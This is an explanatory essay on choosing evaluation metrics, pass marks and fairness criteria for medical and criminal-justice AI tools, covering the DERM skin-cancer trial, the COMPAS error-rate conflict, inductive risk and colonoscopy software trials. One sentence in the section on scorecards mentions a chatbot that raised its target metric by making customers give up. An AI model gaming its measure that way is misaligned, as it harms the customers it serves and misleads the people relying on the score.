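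Medical images pose a different problem, because the right metric depends on what the image is for. *Metrics Reloaded* (Maier-Hein, Reinke and colleagues, 2022) offers a method for choosing metrics. A team first describes its task in a structured "problem fingerprint", which records whether the model has to label a whole image, find objects or trace their outlines. The fingerprint also records which errors matter most, how rare each class is and how reliable the human labels are. The team then follows a flowchart from the fingerprint to a set of metrics. The paper also explains how to apply the metrics to the data, for example when some patients contribute more images than others.

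Two models with the same design may need different metrics. A model that outlines tumours for radiotherapy has to get the edges right, while one that follows moving cells mainly has to find their centres. Choosing a metric for the wrong type of task can hide serious errors. For example, a scan might show one tumour of 1,000 pixels and another of 10. A model that traces the large tumour perfectly but misses the small one has found only one of the two tumours, yet it scores 99.5% on the Dice coefficient, a common measure of overlap that is the F1 score applied to pixels.

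For a mole checker, which labels whole images, Maier-Hein and colleagues generally recommend *expected cost* if some errors are worse than others, because it assigns each type of error its own weight. They add AUROC to measure ranking, and a calibration measure if people will rely on the predicted risks. They prefer several metrics of different kinds to a single one because each has different weaknesses.

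Their recommendations rest on agreement among a consortium of 73 experts, who worked through repeated rounds of surveys and workshops. Every part of the flowchart won more than 75% support. Maier-Hein and colleagues say they had no way to test numerically whether one set of metrics is better than another. Agreement among so many specialists is a good reason to take the advice seriously, but it may partly reflect shared habits.

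Experts also disagree about F1. *Standardised Transparent Orthopaedic Reporting and Modelling for AI (STORM‐AI)*, a reporting guideline for orthopaedic research, describes it as particularly important when one class is rare. *Metrics Reloaded* also allows F-scores, though Van Calster and Collins are among its authors. Some of the disagreement comes from differences in the task. When a model searches a scan for lesions, nobody can count all the places without one, so it makes sense to use a metric that leaves out true negatives, as F1 does. Van Calster and colleagues make no claim about such cases. Where true negatives are easy to count, their objection to F1 is hard to answer. A disease's rarity doesn't determine how harmful it is to miss, and F1 ranks B above A even for someone who would accept 199 false alarms to find one more melanoma.

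### How good is good enough?

Most pass marks are based on current practice, but someone still has to choose whose practice to use as the standard. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues ask whether a tool should match the average human or the best one. They also argue that a tool should outperform dermatologists if it replaces their check-ups, but doesn't need to if it only supplements visits to a family doctor. NICE compared DERM with both teledermatology and face-to-face appointments.

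In a trial of the AI system DERM at a London hospital, researchers based the target for detecting skin cancer on dermatologists' existing performance. In *Accuracy of an artificial intelligence as a medical device*, Marsden, Kemos and colleagues (2024), several of whom worked for DERM's maker, estimated from earlier research that dermatologists catch 91.46% of skin cancers. They adjusted DERM to match this as closely as possible, testing it at two settings, 91% and 92.5%. Because DERM would then catch roughly the same share of cancers as dermatologists, they could test whether it was better at recognising lesions that needed no biopsy or urgent appointment. In the larger, second phase of the trial, DERM recognised 85.1% of these lesions at the 91% setting, compared with 71.3% for dermatologists working from photographs.

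In that comparison, Marsden and colleagues judged DERM by the label it gave a lesion but dermatologists by what they did with the patient. A dermatologist who thought a mole was probably harmless but ordered a biopsy to be safe was marked wrong. DERM's settings in the trial also differed from those in everyday use, where the company aimed to catch more than 95% of melanomas and squamous cell carcinomas and more than 90% of basal cell carcinomas.

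The trial's plan set a *non-inferiority margin*, which is how much worse than current practice a new system may be and still pass, at 1% on specificity. A margin makes sense when a tool has another advantage, such as speed or lower cost, that might make up for a slightly lower score. To pass, the whole confidence interval (the range of differences compatible with the data) must fall within the margin, not just the measured difference.

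Suppose current practice catches 95% of melanomas and the margin is 5 percentage points. A new tool passes if its recall is 1 point lower, with a confidence interval from 4 points lower to 2 points higher. If a smaller study finds the same difference but an interval from 7 points lower to 5 points higher, the tool does not pass, because its recall could be more than 5 points lower. Among the 10,000 people in the example, a 5-point margin permits up to five more missed melanomas. If a tool with 90% recall then becomes current practice and its successor gets the same margin, the lowest acceptable recall falls from 90% to 85%.

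A new tool can also improve on current practice by too little to justify using it, because collecting the data and running the model take time and some tests carry risks. The *minimum worthwhile effect* is the smallest improvement that would justify using the tool. Vickers and colleagues note that in theory any gain in net benefit is worth having, but they suggest accounting for the burden of testing by asking how many people, at most, one would put through a perfect test to find one case. If the answer is 1,000 people per melanoma, the burden of testing 10,000 people equals the benefit of finding 10 melanomas, and at a 1% threshold the net benefit of A and B falls from 75 to 65. If the answer is 100, the burden equals the benefit of finding 100 melanomas, which is more than 75, so neither tool is worth using.

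Even with a clear pass mark, a test may include too few cases to show whether a tool meets it. Suppose the health service requires 90% recall. A caught 95 out of 100 melanomas, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 88.7% to 98.4%, so A's true recall could be above or below 90%. With 1,000 melanomas and the same recall, the interval would narrow to roughly 93% to 96%, but finding that many melanomas would take 100,000 people. The London trial included only eight melanomas in its main analysis, of which DERM caught seven. That is a recall of 87.5%, with an interval from 47% to 99.7%, so the result can't show whether DERM is excellent or dangerous.

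Whoever sets the pass mark should therefore also say how it applies to an uncertain result. Requiring the whole confidence interval to meet the pass mark keeps out bad tools but also rejects good ones that had small studies. If only the measured score has to meet it, more of those good tools are approved, but so are more bad ones. NICE took a middle course by approving DERM temporarily.

Vickers and colleagues think that confidence intervals should have little influence on the final choice. If one bus route home takes 30 minutes on average and another takes 35, they say, a person in a hurry should take the quicker one even if the difference is not statistically significant. The argument works well when the options are equally easy to take up and to abandon. But a hospital that replaces an established service has to retrain staff and sign contracts, and may find it hard to go back, so it has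 reason to want stronger evidence for the new tool than for the existing service. Vickers and colleagues accept that intervals help in deciding whether to do more research, which is often the main question when the interval around a score includes the pass mark.

### Can a team avoid trading one metric against another?

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues identify four choices behind any statement that a system is accurate enough: which metrics to use, how to balance them, how to measure them on representative data, and where to set the pass marks. They developed the analysis for the EU's AI Act, which requires an "appropriate level of accuracy" from high-risk systems. Each of these seemingly technical choices involves a judgement about which errors and which people matter.

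Choosing test data is the decision most easily mistaken for routine work. Developers often use *stratified sampling*, which keeps the proportions of chosen characteristics, such as sex or diagnosis, the same in the training and test data. With several characteristics, some combinations may include too few people. For example, a test set can have the right shares of women and Black people but hardly any Black women. Developers also have to decide whether to divide the data by image or by patient. If images of one patient appear in both the training and test data, the score may be a poor measure of how well the tool will work for new patients.

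The London trial shows that an overall score may reveal little about a small group. Only 25 of the 622 participants (4%) in its main analysis had skin in the three darkest of the six categories dermatologists use. There were only eight melanomas among all the participants, so no statistical method could have given a useful estimate of recall for those 25. Some definitions of fairness would call for a pass mark for each group, but the test set must be large enough to show whether the tool has met each one.

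A team that distrusts combined scores like F1 might report recall and specificity separately and refuse to weigh one against the other. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue that the team still has to make that judgement when it sets a pass mark for each metric.

| Minimum recall | Minimum specificity | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 75% | Passes | Fails |
| 75% | 90% | Fails | Passes |
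| 75% | 75% | Passes | Passes |
| 90% | 90% | Fails | Fails |

The claim holds in this example. The tools are the same in every row, but depending on the pass marks, the health service could find only A acceptable, only B, both or neither. If both pass, someone still has to choose between them.

Separate pass marks for recall and specificity also rule out trade-offs that net benefit allows. Net benefit applies one exchange rate between true positives and false alarms throughout, so enough extra specificity can always make up for a small loss of recall. Suppose that a tool C has 89% recall and 99% specificity, giving 89 true positives and only 99 false alarms. With minimums of 90% recall and 75% specificity, C fails and A passes, although A finds just six more melanomas and raises 1,881 more false alarms. Few people who would reject C for its recall would knowingly accept over 300 extra false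 alarms for each extra melanoma found.

Van Calster and colleagues make a similar objection to demands such as "at least 90% sensitivity". Meeting the same demand can require very different referral thresholds, and so very different exchange rates, depending on the specificity and how common the disease is. A tool that flagged everyone would also meet it. A regulator could reply that a minimum is easy to check and hard to dispute, and that some failures are bad enough to rule out a tool whatever its other merits. Before committing to a minimum, though, the regulator can still work out what it implies for tools close to the line, as with A and C.

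No exchange rate is needed if a new tool has both higher recall and higher specificity than the old one in the same population. The new tool then has the higher net benefit at every referral threshold, and the only remaining questions are its cost and the strength of the evidence.

Reporting the metrics separately is also worthwhile when neither tool is better on every metric, because other people can then weigh the trade-off themselves. A hospital that knows the four counts for A and B can calculate each tool's net benefit at its own referral threshold, which it can't do from F1 scores of 0.09 and 0.24 alone.

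## Why consider ethics when measures are chosen, and not afterwards?

A team could choose its metrics and pass marks on technical grounds, then ask an ethics committee to look at the finished system. The argument against waiting has three premises:

1. Choosing a measure or a pass mark helps to decide which people bear a system's errors.
2. Data alone cannot show which way of sharing out the errors is acceptable.
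3. Early choices settle what data the team collects and what the system learns to do, so correcting them later is expensive or impossible.

If all three are true, the team has to make the ethical judgement while it is choosing its measures.

### Who bears the errors?

*Evaluating Metrics for Impact Quantification* (Jenkins and Nericcio, 2023) describes a hospital official who has to buy one of two tools for detecting diabetic eye disease. A tool with more false positives would lead doctors to treat people who don't need treatment. A tool with more false negatives would delay some patients' treatment until it costs more and is less likely to work. Because false positives mostly harm healthy people and false negatives harm sick ones, the official's choice of tool also affects which group is better protected.

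Errors can also fall more heavily on one group than another. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined how COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict reoffending, had rated defendants in Broward County, Florida. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2016) reports that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of White defendants as high risk. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 28% of Black defendants and 48% of White defendants as low risk. If judges gave a harsher penalty to everyone with a high-risk rating, Black defendants would fare worse on average, whether or not they went on to reoffend. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the gap persisted even for those who faced only minor charges and had few previous offences.

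The same errors would matter differently if a high-risk rating led to help instead of punishment, as is meant to happen with PCRA, a tool used in the US federal courts. Someone wrongly rated high risk would get support they did not need, while someone wrongly rated low risk would not get support they needed. A team therefore can't tell which error rate to worry about until it knows how people will use the result.

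### Can scientists leave the values to others?

Data can show how many errors of each kind a tool makes, but not how bad each one is. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that this is a problem for science in general. No evidence makes a hypothesis completely certain, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how serious a mistake would be. We want to be much surer that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of some ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the risk of drawing a wrong conclusion from evidence *inductive risk*.

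Philosophers in the 1930s and 1940s hoped to keep values out of at least one part of science. As Douglas recounts in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, they separated how scientists come up with an idea from how they justify it, and said that justification should rest only on reason and evidence. Rudner's argument puts values back into justification, because it concerns how much evidence is enough.

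*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) applies the idea to a contest in which researchers used machine learning to predict how people's lives would turn out. The predictions were poor, which suggests that such outcomes are hard to predict. If that conclusion is wrong, governments may pass up tools that would have made their policies more effective and consistent, but if governments wrongly conclude that life outcomes are easy to predict, they may waste public money and harm the people they meant to help. The participants' conclusion could therefore affect people even though none of them had to decide whether to use a tool.

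Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed with Rudner that anyone who accepts a hypothesis has to judge how bad a mistake would be, but concluded that scientists should therefore not accept hypotheses at all. Suppose tests on a sample suggest that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. A doctor who wants to vaccinate a child needs to be surer of this than a vet who wants to vaccinate a pet monkey. If a scientist declares the batch safe or unsafe, the answer may be wrong for one of them. If the strictest standard applied to everyone, the vet would throw away usable vaccine. Jeffrey thought the scientist should report the probability that the batch is safe and let the doctor and the vet each decide what to do.

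AI developers can often follow this advice by publishing well-calibrated risk estimates and letting each hospital set its own referral threshold. That way, no hospital has to adopt someone else's view of how many false alarms are acceptable for each cancer found.

Rudner had anticipated the objection. He said that a scientist who reports a probability of 90% is accepting the hypothesis that it is 90%, and so again has to decide whether the evidence is good enough. Jeffrey replied that scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses about probabilities either. But he considered this one of the most serious difficulties for his own view, and admitted that such difficulties might be fatal to it.

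Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics that Rudner's argument has faults but defends its conclusion for scientists who advise governments. This is partly because of the form in which these scientists must report their results. The makers of some AI products are in a similar position. The skin-cancer app SkinVision, for example, tells users that a mole is low or high risk, so someone had to choose the threshold between the two.

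A larger problem for Jeffrey's division of labour is that someone has to choose which outcome the probability refers to. The care-management tool that Obermeyer and colleagues studied predicted cost, so it would have ranked healthier White patients level with sicker Black patients whatever referral threshold a hospital set. Johnson, who has examined algorithms for predicting reoffending, argues that values enter such systems through their design, not only through the data or the final decision.

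Rudner himself was unimpressed by arguments of this kind, because his opponents could reply that scientists choose which problem to study before the science begins, so the choice tells us nothing about scientific method. That reply may be good in the philosophy of science, but it doesn't help an AI team, which has to choose a target whether or not the choice counts as science.

### A conflict that no technique removes

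People who agree that a tool should be fair may still want incompatible things from it. Researchers who disputed ProPublica's conclusions pointed out that a given COMPAS score meant about the same chance of reoffending for Black and White defendants. Chouldechova's figures support this, implying that about 62% of the Black defendants and 59% of the White defendants rated high-risk reoffended. ProPublica was also right that the false-positive rates differed widely. Chouldechova showed that such a gap was unavoidable because 51% of the Black defendants in the data reoffended, compared with 39% of the White defendants.

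To see why with rounder numbers, suppose a court uses a tool to assess 1,000 defendants in each of two groups. Half of group A will reoffend, but only a quarter of group B. In both groups the tool has a precision of 75% and misses 40% of the people who will reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who will reoffend | 500 | 250 |
| Correctly flagged (60% of them) | 300 | 150 |
| All people flagged (75% of them correctly) | 400 | 200 |
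| Wrongly flagged | 100 | 50 |
| People who will not reoffend | 500 | 750 |
| False-positive rate | 20% | 6.7% |

The tool is equally precise in both groups and misses the same share of reoffenders in each. But among people who will not reoffend, those in group A are three times as likely as those in the other group to be wrongly flagged.

Chouldechova gives the general formula, in which *p* is the share of the group who will reoffend (the *base rate*), PPV is precision, FNR is the miss rate and FPR is the false-positive rate:

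FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The tool correctly flags a share p × (1 − FNR) of the whole group. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, or one for every three at 75% precision. Multiplying the two gives the share of the group that the tool wrongly flags, and dividing that by 1 − p, the share who will not reoffend, gives the false-positive rate. If precision and the miss rate are the same in both groups, only p/(1 − p) differs. It is 1 in group A and 1/3 in group B, so group A's false-positive rate must be three times group B's.

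The formula applies to any method of deciding whom to flag, so it would still apply if a judge replaced the software. Skeem and Lowenkamp, in *Using Algorithms to Address Trade-Offs Inherent in Predicting Recidivism*, likewise describe the trade-off as part of predicting reoffending, whether by a person or an algorithm.

The court could insist on equal false-positive rates, but the tool would then perform worse in another way. If the court lowered group A's rate to 6.7% and kept precision at 75%, the tool would catch only 100 of the 500 reoffenders in that group, and the miss rate would double to 80%. More people would then become victims of crime. If the court instead let group B's rate rise to 20% and kept the miss rate at 40%, the tool would wrongly flag 150 people in group B instead of 50, and precision there would fall to 50%. The court can use the data to compare these harms, but not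 to decide which it should accept.

### How much of the conflict can a team avoid?

The conflict goes away if the tool never makes a mistake or if the base rates are equal. A team usually can't arrange either, but it can check whether the base rates are accurate. Re-arrest is a poor record of offending, so the real difference between groups may be larger or smaller than the recorded one.

The team can also accept small gaps between groups instead of requiring exact equality. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, suggest that a gap of 2, 5 or even 10 percentage points in false-positive rates may be acceptable, depending on what the tool is for. Suppose the base rates are 50% and 40%. If both groups have a precision of 75% and a miss rate of 40%, as before, their false-positive rates are 20% and 13.3%. If the second group's precision is 72% and its miss rate 37%,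 its false-positive rate rises to 16.3%. The groups are then within four percentage points of each other on all three measures. Bell and colleagues found, both in theory and on five real datasets, that many models can meet all three criteria if a team tolerates small gaps.

There is a limit to how small a team can make the gaps it allows. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) proves a version of this limit for two common criteria. The first is that predicted risks are well calibrated in each group, and the second is that people with the same outcome get the same average score whichever group they belong to. A weighted sum of the allowed gaps must be at least the difference in base rates multiplied by the average error of the predictions. If base rates differ by 25 percentage points and the predicted risks are off by 40 points on average, that sum must be at least 10 points.

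A small difference between two groups' error rates can also be a large ratio. Bell and colleagues found that a team often has more models to choose from when it can select only a few people, such as when it has few loans to give. Suppose the court's tool flagged only a third as many people in groups A and B, keeping its precision at 75% and missing 80% of reoffenders in each. The false-positive rates would be 6.7% and 2.2%, less than five points apart, but a person who will not reoffend would be three times as likely to be wrongly flagged in group A as in group B. A team that sets a tolerance should therefore say whether it applies to the difference or the ratio, and why.

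Teams can do much of this before they build anything. The base rates come from the data and the team chooses the tolerances, so Bell and colleagues can estimate in advance whether any model could satisfy both.

Coots and colleagues object to the aim of making the rates equal. In one of their examples, a tool estimates people's risk of lung cancer, and screening is recommended at a risk of 2% or more. They treat this threshold as the point where the benefits of a scan equal its drawbacks, including expense, worry and unnecessary biopsies. In one large set of trial data, the threshold would leave out 44% of Hispanic people with lung cancer, 28% of Asian people, 13% of White people and 10% of Black people. Bringing all four figures to about 15% would require screening Hispanic people at a risk of 1.1%, but Black people only at 2.3%. Some Hispanic people would then have scans likely to do them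 more harm than good, and some Black people would miss scans likely to help them.

Coots and colleagues would instead judge a tool by its consequences, such as years of life gained weighed against the costs of testing. This is a strong objection to equal error rates when everyone who would benefit from a scan can have one. It is weaker if the risk estimates are less reliable for some groups, or if 2% is the wrong threshold for some people. Judging by consequences is itself an ethical position, so someone still has to decide which consequences to count.

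### Can a team repair a bad measure later?

Some choices are easy to reverse. A hospital can change its referral threshold without retraining the model. *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility* (Hsu, Nandy and colleagues, 2022) presents a method that adjusts a finished model's outputs to come as close as possible to meeting three conflicting fairness criteria at once. In experiments, the method improved fairness on all three with little loss of performance.

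A bad target may be repaired. The maker of the care-management tool removed most of the racial gap in illness by predicting a mixture of health and cost. Coots and colleagues describe another repair, to a calculator that estimates a woman's chance of giving birth vaginally after an earlier caesarean. The calculator used race and ethnicity and gave Black and Hispanic women lower chances, so critics suspected that doctors were counselling these women differently about whether to attempt a vaginal birth. Its developers have since produced a version without race that is about as accurate overall. However, they did not report how accurate it is for each group or how often it would favour an attempt, so it is hard to say how the change affected these women.

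These cases suggest that teams can correct early choices. But the new care-management target relied on records of illness, and no comparable record exists for crime. A policing model can also make the available data worse, because police will record more crime where the model sends them, and those records may be used to train the next version. McCradden and colleagues cite work on a model that kept recommending patrols in Black neighbourhoods regardless of the actual crime rate.

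A study can also leave out an outcome that no later analysis of its data can recover. The trial of IDx-DR, a tool that screens for diabetic eye disease, required sensitivity above 75% and specificity above 77.5%. The tool exceeded both, at 87% and 90%. But the trial did not test whether patients saw a specialist sooner or had fewer problems with their sight. Researchers can't work that out from the accuracy figures, so they would need another study.

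Correcting the target later also doesn't help patients who have already missed out on extra care, though it can give future patients a fairer chance of getting it.

The third premise is therefore too strong. It holds for decisions about what to record and about whom, but hardly at all for referral thresholds. A team with limited time for ethical discussion should spend most of it discussing what to record.

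### Looking beyond the model

What a team records depends on what it thinks it is testing. McCradden and colleagues argue that an AI tool is only one part of an *intervention ensemble*, which also includes the knowledge and practices that make the tool useful. They compare the tool to a drug. A drug can cure, do nothing or kill, depending on the dose, the timing and the patient, so researchers have to test the drug and its instructions together.

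They list six things that a team should work out for a medical AI tool:

- what the tool is for and whom it should benefit
- what task it performs, and how its output fits into care
- what level of performance counts as success
- how well it performs in different groups
- under what conditions it works, and where it fails
- how someone will monitor it once it is in use

Considering the whole ensemble raises ethical questions that accuracy figures leave out. IDx-DR may correctly tell two patients to see a specialist when only one of them can get an appointment. Its sensitivity and specificity did not differ significantly by race, ethnicity or sex, which is reassuring but does not show that all groups would benefit equally.

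The point at which doctors use a tool matters too. McCradden and colleagues describe a model for detecting respiratory conditions that did considerably better on patients who already had a chest tube, a treatment for such conditions. Its overall accuracy would therefore overstate its usefulness, because doctors most need a diagnosis before treatment starts. A team could detect this difference in performance only if it had recorded which patients had a tube.

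McCradden and colleagues hope their framework will help more tools succeed in trials. They cite a review in which two-fifths of the AI tools tested in clinical trials did no better than standard care. They acknowledge that they have not yet tested whether the framework helps.

### Should a separate body handle the ethics?

There are good reasons for someone other than the developers to make the ethical judgement. Developers want to release their product, so they have a reason to prefer measures on which it does well. They also have no special authority to decide how many false alarms the public should put up with. An outside committee can include ethicists, patients and people who have nothing to gain from the sale. Jeffrey's example of the doctor and the vet also suggests that the people using a result often know more about what is at stake than the people who produced it.

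The committee can review the plan before the study begins, as research ethics committees do while remaining separate from the researchers they oversee. If it sees only the finished tool and its accuracy figures, it can restrict or reject the tool, but it can't consult outcomes that nobody recorded. The committee can review a plan properly only if the team has set out the ethical choices behind it. Rudner thought that objectivity in science depended on this kind of openness. He argued that scientists who ignored their value judgements would still make them, but haphazardly.

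Some researchers want to go further and turn ethical concerns into numbers. An expert whom Jenkins and Nericcio interviewed said that machine learning works by optimising numbers, so a reliable numerical measure of a moral concern could become part of what a system optimises. Jenkins and Nericcio propose a "Human Impact Scorecard" based on the *capabilities approach* of Martha Nussbaum and Amartya Sen, who ask what people are able to do and be, for example whether they can live in good health or associate freely with others. A team using the scorecard picks the capabilities that matter most in its field and finds a measure for each, which may be a number or a written assessment. A hospital official could then compare two products on the same scorecard.

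A scorecard like this makes it harder to forget something important, but a high score may become the goal. The chatbot in the earlier example ended more chats without staff by making customers give up, and a company could similarly raise a score for "autonomy" without improving autonomy. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues see a related danger in the EU's AI Act. They expect official standards to concentrate on procedure and leave the hard ethical choices to developers, who might then comply by using superficial tests that compare models with each other but reveal little about harm.

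Scores are also less useful where people disagree about what is good. Jenkins and Nericcio contrast medicine, where almost everyone values longer and healthier lives, with software that removes hateful comments from Facebook. Removing more comments might prevent some suicides, but it would also silence some people who had done nothing wrong. A scorecard can show both effects, but it doesn't determine how to weigh them. It is probably safest to use the scorecard as a list of questions and not add the answers into a total.

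### Involving the people affected

If choosing a measure decides who bears the errors, the people who would bear them have a claim to be heard. One way to hear them is *value elicitation*, or asking people directly which trade-offs they would accept. Researchers might ask patients how many unnecessary biopsies they would tolerate to find one more melanoma, and use the answers to set a referral threshold.

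A patient's answer about biopsies might depend on whether the question mentions one biopsy or a hundred. Jeffrey noted a similar difficulty with using bets to measure how strongly people believe something. Someone who is fairly confident may bet $1 at even odds but refuse to bet $1,000, although their confidence is the same. Patients will also disagree with one another, and an average can hide the disagreement. Delphi panels, which survey a group repeatedly until its views converge, are one way to deal with this.

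In *participatory design*, people help decide what the system is for before anyone asks them about thresholds. Bell and colleagues imagine a high school that wants to predict which pupils will fail ninth grade so it can offer them tutoring. Its administrators may want to select equal numbers of privileged and underprivileged pupils, and to avoid passing over anyone who badly needs help. Pupils and parents might raise other concerns, such as the embarrassment of being singled out or the lessons a pupil would miss. Those concerns would call for new outcome measures, not just a different threshold.

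Bell and colleagues consider conversations with affected people necessary for choosing a fairness metric. But their experiments tested whether models could satisfy several metrics at once, not whether such conversations lead to different choices. Some evidence suggests that people outside a data science team can change a measure. Vets helped one person Guerdan and colleagues interviewed to improve the rules for identifying a disease, and the race variable was removed from the birth calculator after public criticism. However, the vets were experts, not people who would bear the consequences of errors, and neither case shows that patients became healthier. To find out whether participation improves results, researchers would have to compare similar projects with and without it and track what happened to the people served.

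A team can also write *equity outcomes* into a study's protocol, the plan researchers write before they start. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, describes a weak and a strong version in its catalogue of AI metrics. The weak version requires a tool to benefit different groups about equally, and the strong version requires it to narrow the gap between them. Suppose 10 people per 1,000 in one group get a late cancer diagnosis, and 20 per 1,000 in another. If a tool prevents two late diagnoses per 1,000 in each group, it meets the weak version, but the gap stays at 10. If it prevents two in the first group and six in the second, the gap falls to 6 and it meets the strong version.

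The choice between these versions affects how many people a study needs and from which groups, so the team has to make it before recruitment starts. According to the OECD's catalogue, it may also be hard to know in advance whether a well-intentioned tool will harm or benefit one group more than another. The team can still commit in advance to measuring the outcome in each group, and recruit enough people from each to get a useful answer.

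## What do trials of AI in health measure, and does the choice change the verdict?

In a randomised trial, researchers assign patients by chance to receive a treatment or not, and choose in advance one *primary outcome* that will decide the main verdict. Most published trials of medical AI end in a favourable verdict, but the primary outcome is often what a doctor or a machine detected rather than whether patients lived longer or felt better.

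Han, Acosta and colleagues (2024), in *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, reviewed 86 trials published between 2018 and late 2023. Seventy (81%) had a favourable result on the primary outcome. In 46 trials that outcome was diagnostic yield or performance, such as the share of patients in whom a doctor found a polyp. Another 18 measured how well staff managed care, 15 measured patients' behaviour or symptoms, and seven measured clinicians' decisions.

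Diagnostic measures don't seem to explain the high success rate, since 35 of the 46 diagnostic trials (76%) were favourable, compared with 35 of the other 40 (88%). Many of the others also measured outcomes that a patient wouldn't notice, such as the hours that blood glucose stayed within a target range. The high success rate still calls for caution because most of the trials took place at a single centre, half had fewer than about 360 patients, and journals may be less likely to publish failures. Eight of the 16 trials that failed on their primary outcome reported a significant improvement on a secondary one, so if every team had been free to pick its main outcome afterwards, the number of favourable trials could have risen from 70 to 78.

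In *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, Ceccarelli, Montagnani and colleagues (2026) searched up to January 2026 and found 54 trials, of which 40 (74%) were positive. Their inclusion rules differed from those of the earlier review, so the drop from 81% can't be read as a trend. They also counted diagnostic accuracy as a clinical outcome, along with symptoms and deaths, so their total doesn't show how many of the tools helped patients.

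Narrower reviews from 2026 separate measures of how care is delivered from measures of patient outcomes. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular care* (Ong, Ang and colleagues, 2026) found that 22 of 31 heart trials reported a benefit, mostly on intermediate measures such as how long it took to read a scan. *Real-World Effectiveness of AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support in Primary Care* (Jain, Wu and Wang, 2026) found only two trials that measured outcomes important to patients, and neither showed a benefit. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (Taj, Osman and colleagues, 2026) found consistent improvements in how staff delivered care. Four of its nine studies also reported fewer deaths, but three of those four were not randomised.

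### When can a surrogate replace what patients feel?

A *surrogate outcome* is something a health study measures in place of an outcome that patients feel. For example, a study might measure blood pressure instead of strokes, or polyps instead of bowel cancers. Researchers like surrogates because these change sooner, or in more people, than the real outcome does.

A surrogate can rise and fall with the outcome and still be a poor replacement for it, because a tool that changes the surrogate may not change the outcome. Doctors who find more *adenomas*, the growths from which most bowel cancers develop, have patients who are less likely to get bowel cancer later. But those doctors may also remove growths more completely, or be better at spotting the dangerous ones. Software that only raises the number of adenomas found might therefore prevent fewer cancers than we would expect from comparing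 doctors.

The tool must also have no large effect by another route. If it finds more adenomas but makes doctors careless about everything it doesn't flag, the adenoma count will rise but may not reflect the harm from that carelessness.

The best evidence for a surrogate comes from earlier trials that measured both the surrogate and the outcome it stands in for. If the treatments that improved the surrogate most also improved the outcome most, researchers can use the surrogate to predict the outcome with some confidence. Even then, the prediction holds only for similar treatments, so a link found in trials of training for doctors may not hold for software.

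### Colonoscopy: polyps found or cancers prevented?

During a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and removes any growths, called polyps, that might become cancer. AI software can analyze the video and mark possible polyps on the screen. Gastroenterology supplied 37 of the 86 trials that Han and colleagues reviewed, and all but one of those 37 had diagnostic yield or performance as the primary outcome. The usual measure is the *adenoma detection rate*, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a type of precancerous polyp.

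By that measure, the software works. The 2025 position statement from the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy (ESGE), *Use of computer-assisted detection (CADe) colonoscopy in colorectal cancer screening and surveillance*, draws on 44 trials with more than 30,000 patients and on a computer model of patient outcomes over ten years.

| Measure | Without AI | With AI | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
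| Patients with at least one adenoma | 36.7% | 44.7% | Trials |
| Patients with at least one advanced growth | 11.5% | 12.7% | Trials |
| Detection rate for harmless (non-neoplastic) polyps | 28.8% | 34.0% | Trials |
| Bowel cancers within ten years, per 10,000 patients | 82 | 71 | Model |
| Deaths from bowel cancer within ten years, per 10,000 | 15 | 13 | Model |
| Patients needing follow-up colonoscopies, per 10,000 | – | 635 more | Model |

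The gain from the software shrinks as the measure gets closer to what patients care about. Doctors using the software found about 22 more adenomas per 100 colonoscopies, but only about one of the 22 was advanced, meaning larger or more abnormal and so more likely to become cancer. Without the software, about 12 of every 65 adenomas were advanced. The comparison is rough because these averages come from overlapping but not identical sets of trials, but it suggests that the extra adenomas found with the software are, on average, less dangerous than the ones doctors already find.

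The modelled benefit also depends on the surrogate. None of the 44 trials measured cancers or deaths, so the modellers took the link between doctors' detection rates and later cancers from an observational study and applied it to the software. This assumes that finding an adenoma with AI's help prevents as much cancer as a more skilful doctor finding one, which is disputed. If it prevents less, the software would prevent fewer than the modelled 11 cancers per 10,000 patients. Even at 11, about 58 people would need extra follow-up colonoscopies for each cancer prevented, and more than 300 for each death prevented.

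Three expert bodies published guidance based on this evidence in 2025 and reached different conclusions. The American Gastroenterological Association (AGA) made no recommendation because it had very low certainty about the evidence, as HealthDay reported in *AGA Finds No Clear Evidence for or Against AI-Assisted Colonoscopy* (2025). A panel convened by the medical journal *The BMJ*, which had shared its evidence review with the AGA, recommended against the software, according to The Hospitalist (2025). ESGE's panel voted 13 to 6 in favour of it.

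The panels considered slightly different questions. *Computer aided detection and diagnosis of polyps in adult patients undergoing colonoscopy*, the *BMJ* guideline, covers anyone having a colonoscopy, while ESGE left out people examined because of symptoms. But that difference can't explain the split within the ESGE panel, whose members all considered the same question and figures. The case against the software put more value on avoiding extra colonoscopies, anxiety and overdiagnosis, while the case for it put more value on the chance of avoiding cancer. Each side claimed that most well-informed patients would agree with it, although the *BMJ* panel had found no relevant studies of what patients want and both panels had to guess.

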